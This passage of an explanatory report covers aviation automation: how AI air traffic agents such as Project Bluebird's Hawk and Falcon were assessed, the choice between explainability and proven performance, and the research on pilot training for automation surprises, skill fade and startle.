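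Kirwan concludes that the requirements suit designs at different stages and with different amounts of autonomy, and that design teams found them acceptable. The test was whether the requirements gave the teams new and convincing ideas for improving their designs. This doesn't show that pilots or controllers make fewer mistakes with a system that meets all 165 requirements. To test that, researchers would have to compare the mistakes people make with versions of the same assistant designed with and without the requirements.

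Long lists can also become outdated. Kirwan left out large language models because he understood EU law to rule them out for safety-critical systems. About a year later, EASA's draft third concept paper included them, under strict limits.

### Giving software a trainee controller's exam

Project Bluebird, a British research partnership, tested its Hawk and Falcon agents much as a training college tests its students. In *Human-in-the-Loop Testing of AI Agents for Air Traffic Control*, each agent controlled traffic in three 30-minute exercises that its developers had not been able to practice on. Instructors graded its work and wrote reports, and a separate assessor used the grades and reports to decide whether each skill was satisfactory. To pass, an agent had to be satisfactory in every skill.

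| Skill | Falcon, January 2025 | Hawk, January 2025 | Hawk, August 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory |
| Controlling | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Planning | Unsatisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |
| Coordination with other sectors | Satisfactory | Unsatisfactory | Satisfactory |

According to the assessors' comments, both agents kept aircraft the required distance apart, but both failed on safety. Controllers learn to give instructions that keep aircraft separated even if no further instructions follow, for example because the radio fails. In one assessment, Hawk failed to ensure separation in this way six times and gave one unsafe clearance. Both agents would have received full marks if a computer had scored them only on losses of separation.

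To test whether instructors agree with one another, at least seven of them independently graded each of 19 recorded exercises, some controlled by trainees and some by agents. Their agreement was 0.64 on a scale where 0 means no agreement and 1 means identical rankings, and they were about as consistent when grading agents as when grading people. That is enough agreement to separate strong work from weak, but a borderline result could depend on who was grading.

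*A Probabilistic Digital Twin of UK En Route Airspace* (2026) describes Hawk's second result as close to a pass. Hawk failed only one skill, but it was the most important one. The exam also left out radio communication and the skills that the college groups under human factors, such as recovering from mistakes. Even a pass would only have matched an early stage of a controller's training, in a fictional sector.

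The result also depends on the simulator. The researchers replayed trainees' instructions in it and compared the aircraft's paths with those in the college's own simulator. In all three exercises, the differences in path for more than 92% of aircraft stayed within limits that instructors thought unlikely to change the conflicts, and the researchers checked the rest by hand. In *A framework for assuring the accuracy and fidelity*, Keane, Pepper and colleagues (2026) are building a formal argument that links each claim about the simulator to the evidence it needs. They do not yet claim it is complete, and it does not cover the agents' safety or explanations.

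### Explanations or proven performance

The pilots' associations' paper *ECA & IFALPA on Artificial Intelligence in Civil Aviation* (2025) calls for transparent and explainable systems, and the European association told Halldale that "black box" systems are unsuitable for safety-critical work. The associations argue that pilots can't take responsibility for a decision they can't examine. However, the Spanish traffic planners in the trials by Valle and colleagues trusted an unexplained program because it worked, and the controllers who watched Hawk understood it fairly well but still thought it controlled traffic badly.

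In a hypothetical comparison, two tools each give 10,000 recommendations. The first gets 100 wrong but explains its recommendations well enough for controllers to catch 60 of the errors, so 40 get through. The second explains nothing, and controllers catch none of its errors, but it makes only ten, so it is clearly safer.

Now suppose that the second tool's developers had tested it on very little stormy weather, and that one in five of its recommendations in storms is wrong. If 200 of the 10,000 recommendations involve storms, it makes about 40 more errors, and about 50 go uncaught in total. If storms don't affect the first tool, the first tool is safer. Performance data are the better evidence for conditions that the developers tested thoroughly. Explanations are most valuable in conditions they missed, provided that the controller can see information the tool lacks and has time to act on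 it.

Regulators should therefore identify what they are relying on the pilot or controller to do when they approve a system. If a Level 1B tool is acceptable only because controllers will catch its mistakes, the developer should have to show this in trials that include wrong recommendations. If a system acts too quickly for anyone to check, regulators must judge its safety by its performance, however well it explains its actions.

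## Training standards and the evidence for them

Regulators can count on pilots and controllers to catch an automated system's mistakes only if someone has taught them how. The law requires some of this training, but much of the detail is in non-binding guidance.

### Rules and advice

The FAA's 2022 guidance on flight path management, Advisory Circular 120-123, describes one acceptable way for US airlines to teach topics they are required to cover, such as hand flying and managing automation. The circular is not law, and airlines may teach these topics in other acceptable ways. It also lists maneuvers that separate FAA rules require airline pilots to practice, including flying by hand without reliable airspeed readings, recovering from stalls, and recovering from upsets, in which the aircraft pitches or banks far outside its normal range.

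| Subject | Binding | Advice or choice |
|---|---|---|
| Upsets and stalls | US airline pilots must practice recoveries. New European airline pilots must also take a course with at least three hours in a real aircraft. | How instructors build the scenarios |
| Evidence-based training | EU airlines that adopt it need approval and must follow its rules. | Whether to adopt it |
| TCAS | EU airlines must train crews until they are competent. | FAA guidance on which advisories to practice |
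| Controllers' recent practice | EU air traffic units must set a minimum number of hours, and a maximum gap of no more than 90 days. | How many hours |

Evidence-based training replaces much of the traditional list of repeated maneuvers with varied scenarios chosen using accident and operational data. Instructors assess eight competencies, including communication, decision making and flying with and without automation.

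European Regulation 2015/340 limits controllers' time away from work, which ensures recent practice but not practice without automated tools. A controller could meet these limits by working every day with a conflict detector that never fails.

The FAA advises airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand on ordinary trips, including whole departures and arrivals, when conditions allow. It advises against quotas such as ten hours a month unless scientific evidence supports them.

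### Handling an automation surprise

The FAA uses the term "unintended autoflight state" for automation that guides the aircraft in a way the pilots did not intend, whether or not anything has failed. Much of its advice on such states comes from ACT ARC (2017), a committee on airline training. The pilot who notices the problem should tell the other. The crew should then return to the previous state or disconnect the system before analyzing what happened.

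In one of the committee's examples, a pilot dials a heading into the speed window. Suppose the aircraft is flying at 250 knots and the controller assigns a heading of 210 degrees. The pilot enters 210 in the speed window, so the aircraft keeps going straight and the engines reduce power.

1. **Secure the flight path.** The pilot flying checks the aircraft's attitude, altitude and speed. It is level and under control, but it needs to turn and must not become too slow.
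2. **State what the aircraft is doing.** The pilot says, "Not turning, speed reducing." This gives the other pilot the facts without guessing at a cause.
3. **Reduce or disconnect the automation.** If neither pilot immediately sees the mistake, the pilot flying disconnects the autopilot and autothrottle, turns by hand and restores the speed.
4. **Diagnose.** The other pilot, who has been monitoring the turn, finds 210 in the speed window and corrects both settings. The crew can then reconnect the automation.

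Crews rarely get realistic practice at noticing errors. ACT ARC noted that simulators did not let instructors easily introduce an error without the crew's knowledge, so instructors had to wait for a real mistake or just talk about one. This practice matters because, in one industry sample the committee cites, pilots missed 44% of input errors that affected the flight path.

### When disconnecting makes matters worse

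Disconnecting only part of the automation can leave the rest set to the wrong target. If the pilot in this example disconnects only the autopilot, the autothrottle will keep slowing the aircraft toward 210 knots while the pilot concentrates on the turn. The flight director bars may still point straight ahead.

An autopilot may also be compensating for an imbalance, such as uneven fuel or thrust, so the aircraft can start to roll as soon as the pilot disconnects the autopilot. The FAA recommends practicing with an out-of-trim aircraft, which holds its attitude only while the pilot keeps pressure on the controls.

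The FAA advises against using automation in an upset unless the aircraft has a system designed to recover from one. Pilots of these aircraft need to know how to use the system and how to recognize when it isn't working. Some airspace procedures require the autopilot because they demand precise flying.

Disconnecting the automation helps only if the crew can fly the aircraft well by hand. On Air France 447, the autopilot disconnected itself, and the pilot flying then stalled an aircraft that had been cruising normally.

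### Which flying skills fade

Bainbridge predicted that people who supervise automation would lose both their control skills and their awareness of what the system is doing. Evidence from airline pilots supports the second prediction more strongly than the first.

Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747-400 simulator with different amounts of automation. The pilots' instrument scanning and hand flying were mostly intact, even when they said they rarely practiced these skills. They had more frequent and more serious problems with the mental work of flying, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding which navigation step came next and recognizing failed instruments. Performance on these tasks was related to how often pilots thought about something other than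 the flight while the automation was on.

A larger study did find that long-haul pilots, who make fewer landings, followed the approach path less accurately than short-haul pilots when flying by hand. In *Flying the Needles* (2016), Haslbeck and Hoermann tested 126 randomly selected airline pilots on a manual approach without flight director guidance. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total flying experience did.

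The two results are compatible, because a pilot can lose precision and still fly acceptably. Neither study followed the same pilots over several years, so the results show differences between pilots rather than a measured decline. Long-haul and short-haul pilots also fly different aircraft, which could explain part of the gap.

If mental skills are the weaker point, hand flying with the map and flight director switched on will not be enough practice. The FAA similarly says that a pilot who takes over on the final approach in a test, with the aircraft already set up to land, mainly demonstrates physical control. Taking over 20 miles out, without the flight director, autothrust or guidance from air traffic control, also requires the pilot to plan the descent and manage the aircraft's energy.

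### Startle and surprise

Pilots who have kept their skills may still respond badly when something happens suddenly. *Startle* is a reflex triggered by an intense stimulus, such as a bang or flash. According to NLR's *Startle Effect Management* (2018), a research report for EASA, the reflex lasts no more than 1.5 seconds but can disrupt a complex physical task for up to 10 seconds. *Surprise* is a mismatch between what a person expects and what they observe. It usually lasts longer than startle because the person has to work out what is happening.

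A lightning strike can both startle and surprise pilots. An aircraft that silently fails to begin its descent can only surprise them, and many automation surprises are silent in this way.

*Human Factors Associated with Startle and Surprise Events in Aviation*, an analysis of incident reports sent to NASA, found that loss of aircraft control was 2.4 times as common in startle reports. This doesn't establish that startle caused the loss of control, since a sudden roll is itself startling.

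### The NLR and KLM experiment

NLR worked with the airline KLM on a technique for both reactions. Pilots press back into their seats, breathe deeply, relax their muscles and check on their colleague. They then call out what they see, hear, feel and smell before interpreting it and deciding what to do. If the aircraft is out of control or the people on board are in immediate danger, they deal with that first.

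The report's summary lists 40 pilots, but its results chapter lists 44. All were volunteers, and half had experience as instructors. They had about an hour and a half of classroom teaching, then coaching in a simulator. Only 20 took a simulator test before any training, and 19 of these provided usable results.

| Behavior | Before training | After all training |
|---|---|---|
| Stayed calm | 17 of 19 | 15 of 19 |
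| Called out observations before interpreting them | 8 of 19 | 16 of 19 |
| Checked on the colleague | 4 of 19 | 13 of 19 |
| Breathed deeply | 0 of 15 | 11 of 15 |

NLR treats the improvement in calling out observations, from 42% to 84%, as the main result. The improvement was about 0.6 standard deviations and statistically significant (p = 0.016). NLR did not find the other changes significant, but the rise from none to 11 of 15 pilots breathing deeply is very unlikely to be chance. That rise shows that pilots did what their instructors had just taught them, which is easier to achieve than getting them to handle an emergency better.

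The experiment had no untrained comparison group, and the pilots faced different events before and after training. In the first test, the pilot flying lost the main displays, and in the last, lightning froze the mode control panel. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from an easier event or from practice in the simulator.

EASA's *Startle and Surprise Effect Management*, a summary of the project, says classroom and simulator training together are significantly more effective than classroom training alone. NLR's counts support this only weakly. Of 41 pilots tested after the classroom session and again after simulator coaching, 11 got better at calling out observations and four got worse. Chance alone would produce a difference this large about one time in eight. Among the 36 pilots measured on deep breathing, the number who did it fell from 24 to 18.

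About two months later, 18 pilots answered a follow-up questionnaire. Nine had experienced a startling or surprising event since the training, but only one of them had used the technique to control their emotions during it. Seven of the 18 had used it in other situations and found it calming. On real flights, the other pilot often hadn't had the training, which may have made the technique harder to use.

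### Using the technique in service

The airline introduced a revised version, called the Reset Method, in 2018, according to Halldale's *First Look*. *Airline Pilots' Perceived Operational Benefit of a Startle and Surprise Management Method*, by Vlaskamp, Landman and colleagues, describes the experience of ten pilots who had learned it. They liked the method but often used only parts of it, and they seldom tensed and relaxed their muscles. They most valued checking on the other pilot, and one said this had kept the two of them from working separately on the same problem.

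The pilots' main difficulty with the method was an urge to act immediately. Vlaskamp and colleagues call this the "startle paradox" because the more stressed pilots are, the more they need the method and the harder it is to start. The pilots also saw no real benefit in using it for automation surprises, since they usually knew what was happening and had only expected something else. A follow-up survey found no significant difference between startle and surprise, so this view may not be typical. Seven of the ten pilots interviewed were instructors.

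How pilots learn a method may also affect whether they use it. In *Pilot Evaluations of a Non-Verbal Startle and Surprise Management Method*, Landman, Groen and colleagues (2019) used a recorded video to teach the method to 38 airline pilots. Only seven (18.4%) applied it in the simulator exercise that followed, and many doubted it would be useful on real flights.

Landman, van Middelaar and colleagues, in *The Effectiveness of a Mnemonic-Type Startle and Surprise Management Procedure for Pilots*, tested another version of the procedure with pilots flying alone in a moving simulator. Vlaskamp and colleagues cite this test as evidence that such methods improve decisions. Because the pilots flew alone, however, the test couldn't include checking on a colleague, the step that airline pilots valued most.

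### How much startle slows thinking

*Relationships Between Pilots’ Startle and Surprise Responses and Information-Processing Performance* (Chen, Landman and colleagues, 2026) reports a more precise experiment, in which 26 professional pilots each flew eight scenarios alone in a moving simulator. Six of the scenarios included an event such as an engine failure, a lightning strike or a false stall warning. During each event, the pilots heard a number every 2.5 seconds and clicked a button once if it was odd or twice if it was even. Afterwards they rated their startle and surprise on scales from 1 to 5.

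Each extra point of startle on the 1-to-5 scale added 49 milliseconds to the time pilots took to answer (p = 0.005), an effect of 0.36 standard deviations. Going from 1 to 5 would therefore add about a fifth of a second. Surprise added only 2 milliseconds a point, and the data make an effect larger than about 25 milliseconds unlikely. Neither startle nor surprise significantly affected accuracy.

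Surprise may still slow pilots down. Chen and colleagues controlled for differences between scenarios, so they compared pilots who had faced the same event. If an event surprised and slowed nearly everyone, the delay would count as an effect of the scenario rather than of surprise. This is plausible because the average surprise rating was about 4 or higher for five of the six events. Pilots did answer more slowly in the more surprising scenarios, but those scenarios were also more startling and often harder to fly.

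The number task also measures how quickly people process simple information, not how long they take to realize they have misunderstood the automation. A fifth of a second matters little to a pilot who spends two minutes wondering why a descent hasn't begun. *Distinguishing Startle from Surprise Events Based on Physiological Signals* (2025) describes an earlier experiment with a different pattern. In a game that simulates piloting tasks, startle had the stronger effect on the body, while surprise mainly affected performance.

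### Training for unfamiliar events

Pilots are hard to surprise in a simulator because they expect something to go wrong. They can learn to recognize an exercise rather than the problem it represents. *Sensemaking following surprise in the cockpit* (Rankin, Woltjer and Field, 2016) describes an experiment by Casner and colleagues (2013) in which pilots responded quickly to abnormal events in a familiar training scenario. When similar events occurred in a different context, the pilots had trouble recognizing them and recalling the right response.

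In *Training Pilots for Unexpected Events* (2018), Landman and colleagues tested less predictable training as a possible remedy. Two groups of pilots practiced handling control problems in a simulator, but the second group's practice was more varied and harder to anticipate. That group later did better at applying what they had learned to an unexpected problem. Because this experiment had a comparison group, it is stronger evidence than NLR's before-and-after results. But the researchers tested the pilots soon after training, so the advantage may not last until an emergency several months later.

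Realism has a similar benefit in TCAS training, where crews followed commands more often after practicing with conflicting traffic information. This case is easier because the correct response is almost always to follow the command. Automation surprises have no single correct response, so pilots must first recognize what kind of problem they have.

A good test of how long the effects of training last would compare pilots who had varied practice with pilots who had the usual exercises. Six months later, both groups would face a failure that neither had practiced, during a session on another subject. Researchers would measure how long the pilots took to make the aircraft safe and whether they found the cause. They could not infer these results from the pilots' confidence. In the NLR experiment, 38 of 44 pilots felt well or very well prepared after the training, yet hardly any of those who answered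 the follow-up had used the technique when an event occurred.

### Procedures or understanding

Airlines can teach pilots procedures or how the automation works. Procedures suit urgent problems that have the same solution whatever the cause. For example, a pilot who hears a stall warning should lower the nose before working out why the aircraft slowed down.

A procedure helps only if the pilot recognizes when to use it. Many of the pilots Mauro and colleagues tested could not explain what the automation had done when it was working properly, so they might not recognize a familiar problem in a slightly different form. But Rankin and colleagues, who interviewed 20 pilots about 48 surprises, argue that pilots' knowledge of such complex systems is inevitably incomplete.

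More technical knowledge may not help by itself. NLR describes an experiment by Kochan in which pilots faced unexpected problems in an aircraft that could imitate other types. Pilots with more flying expertise did not handle the problems significantly better, but pilots with good judgment did, even if they had less expertise. The problems were aerodynamic, however, and detailed knowledge may matter more when the problem is a hidden rule in the flight management system.

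Airlines can teach a few principles that apply to many modes. The FAA wants pilots to know whether nose angle or engine thrust controls the speed in each mode. This would have been useful on Asiana 214, whose pilot did not realize that nothing was automatically controlling the speed. Pilots could also learn what ends each mode and what replaces it, then practice situations where the obvious action doesn't work. A list of button presses might be enough for a routine flight, but it does little to help pilots work out why the aircraft isn't responding as they expect.

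### Training or redesign

Critics can reasonably object that airlines are training people to cope with systems that manufacturers should have made clearer. Suppose a confusing mode change happens 1,000 times a year at one airline, and trained crews miss one in ten, or 100 a year. If a redesign cut the number of these changes to 50, crews could miss at most 50. Airlines also have to repeat training as pilots forget it or change aircraft, while a redesign works on every flight.

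The usual reply is that no interface can remove every surprise. Kochan and colleagues examined 638 accident and incident reports involving unexpected events. According to NLR, the most common factors included the aircraft's position, in 66% of the reports, and air traffic control, in 51%. Automation was a factor in 15%. These reports are not a random sample of flights, and automation may have contributed to some of the position errors. But even with perfectly clear automation, pilots would have to deal with weather, mechanical failures and other people's mistakes.

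The FAA accepts that airlines can't train pilots for every possible malfunction. This justifies general training for the unexpected, but it is also a reason for manufacturers not to rely on training to fix a particular confusing mode. If trained crews keep making the same mistake with that mode, the manufacturer should change the mode or its display.

Redesigning a system can take years, so airlines may need to train pilots in the meantime. Such training is a poor reason to delay the redesign, because pilots may know the procedure and still be unable to carry it out. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines 302 had information about the 737 MAX fault and switched off the motor that was pushing the nose down, but they could not turn the manual wheel meant to replace it.
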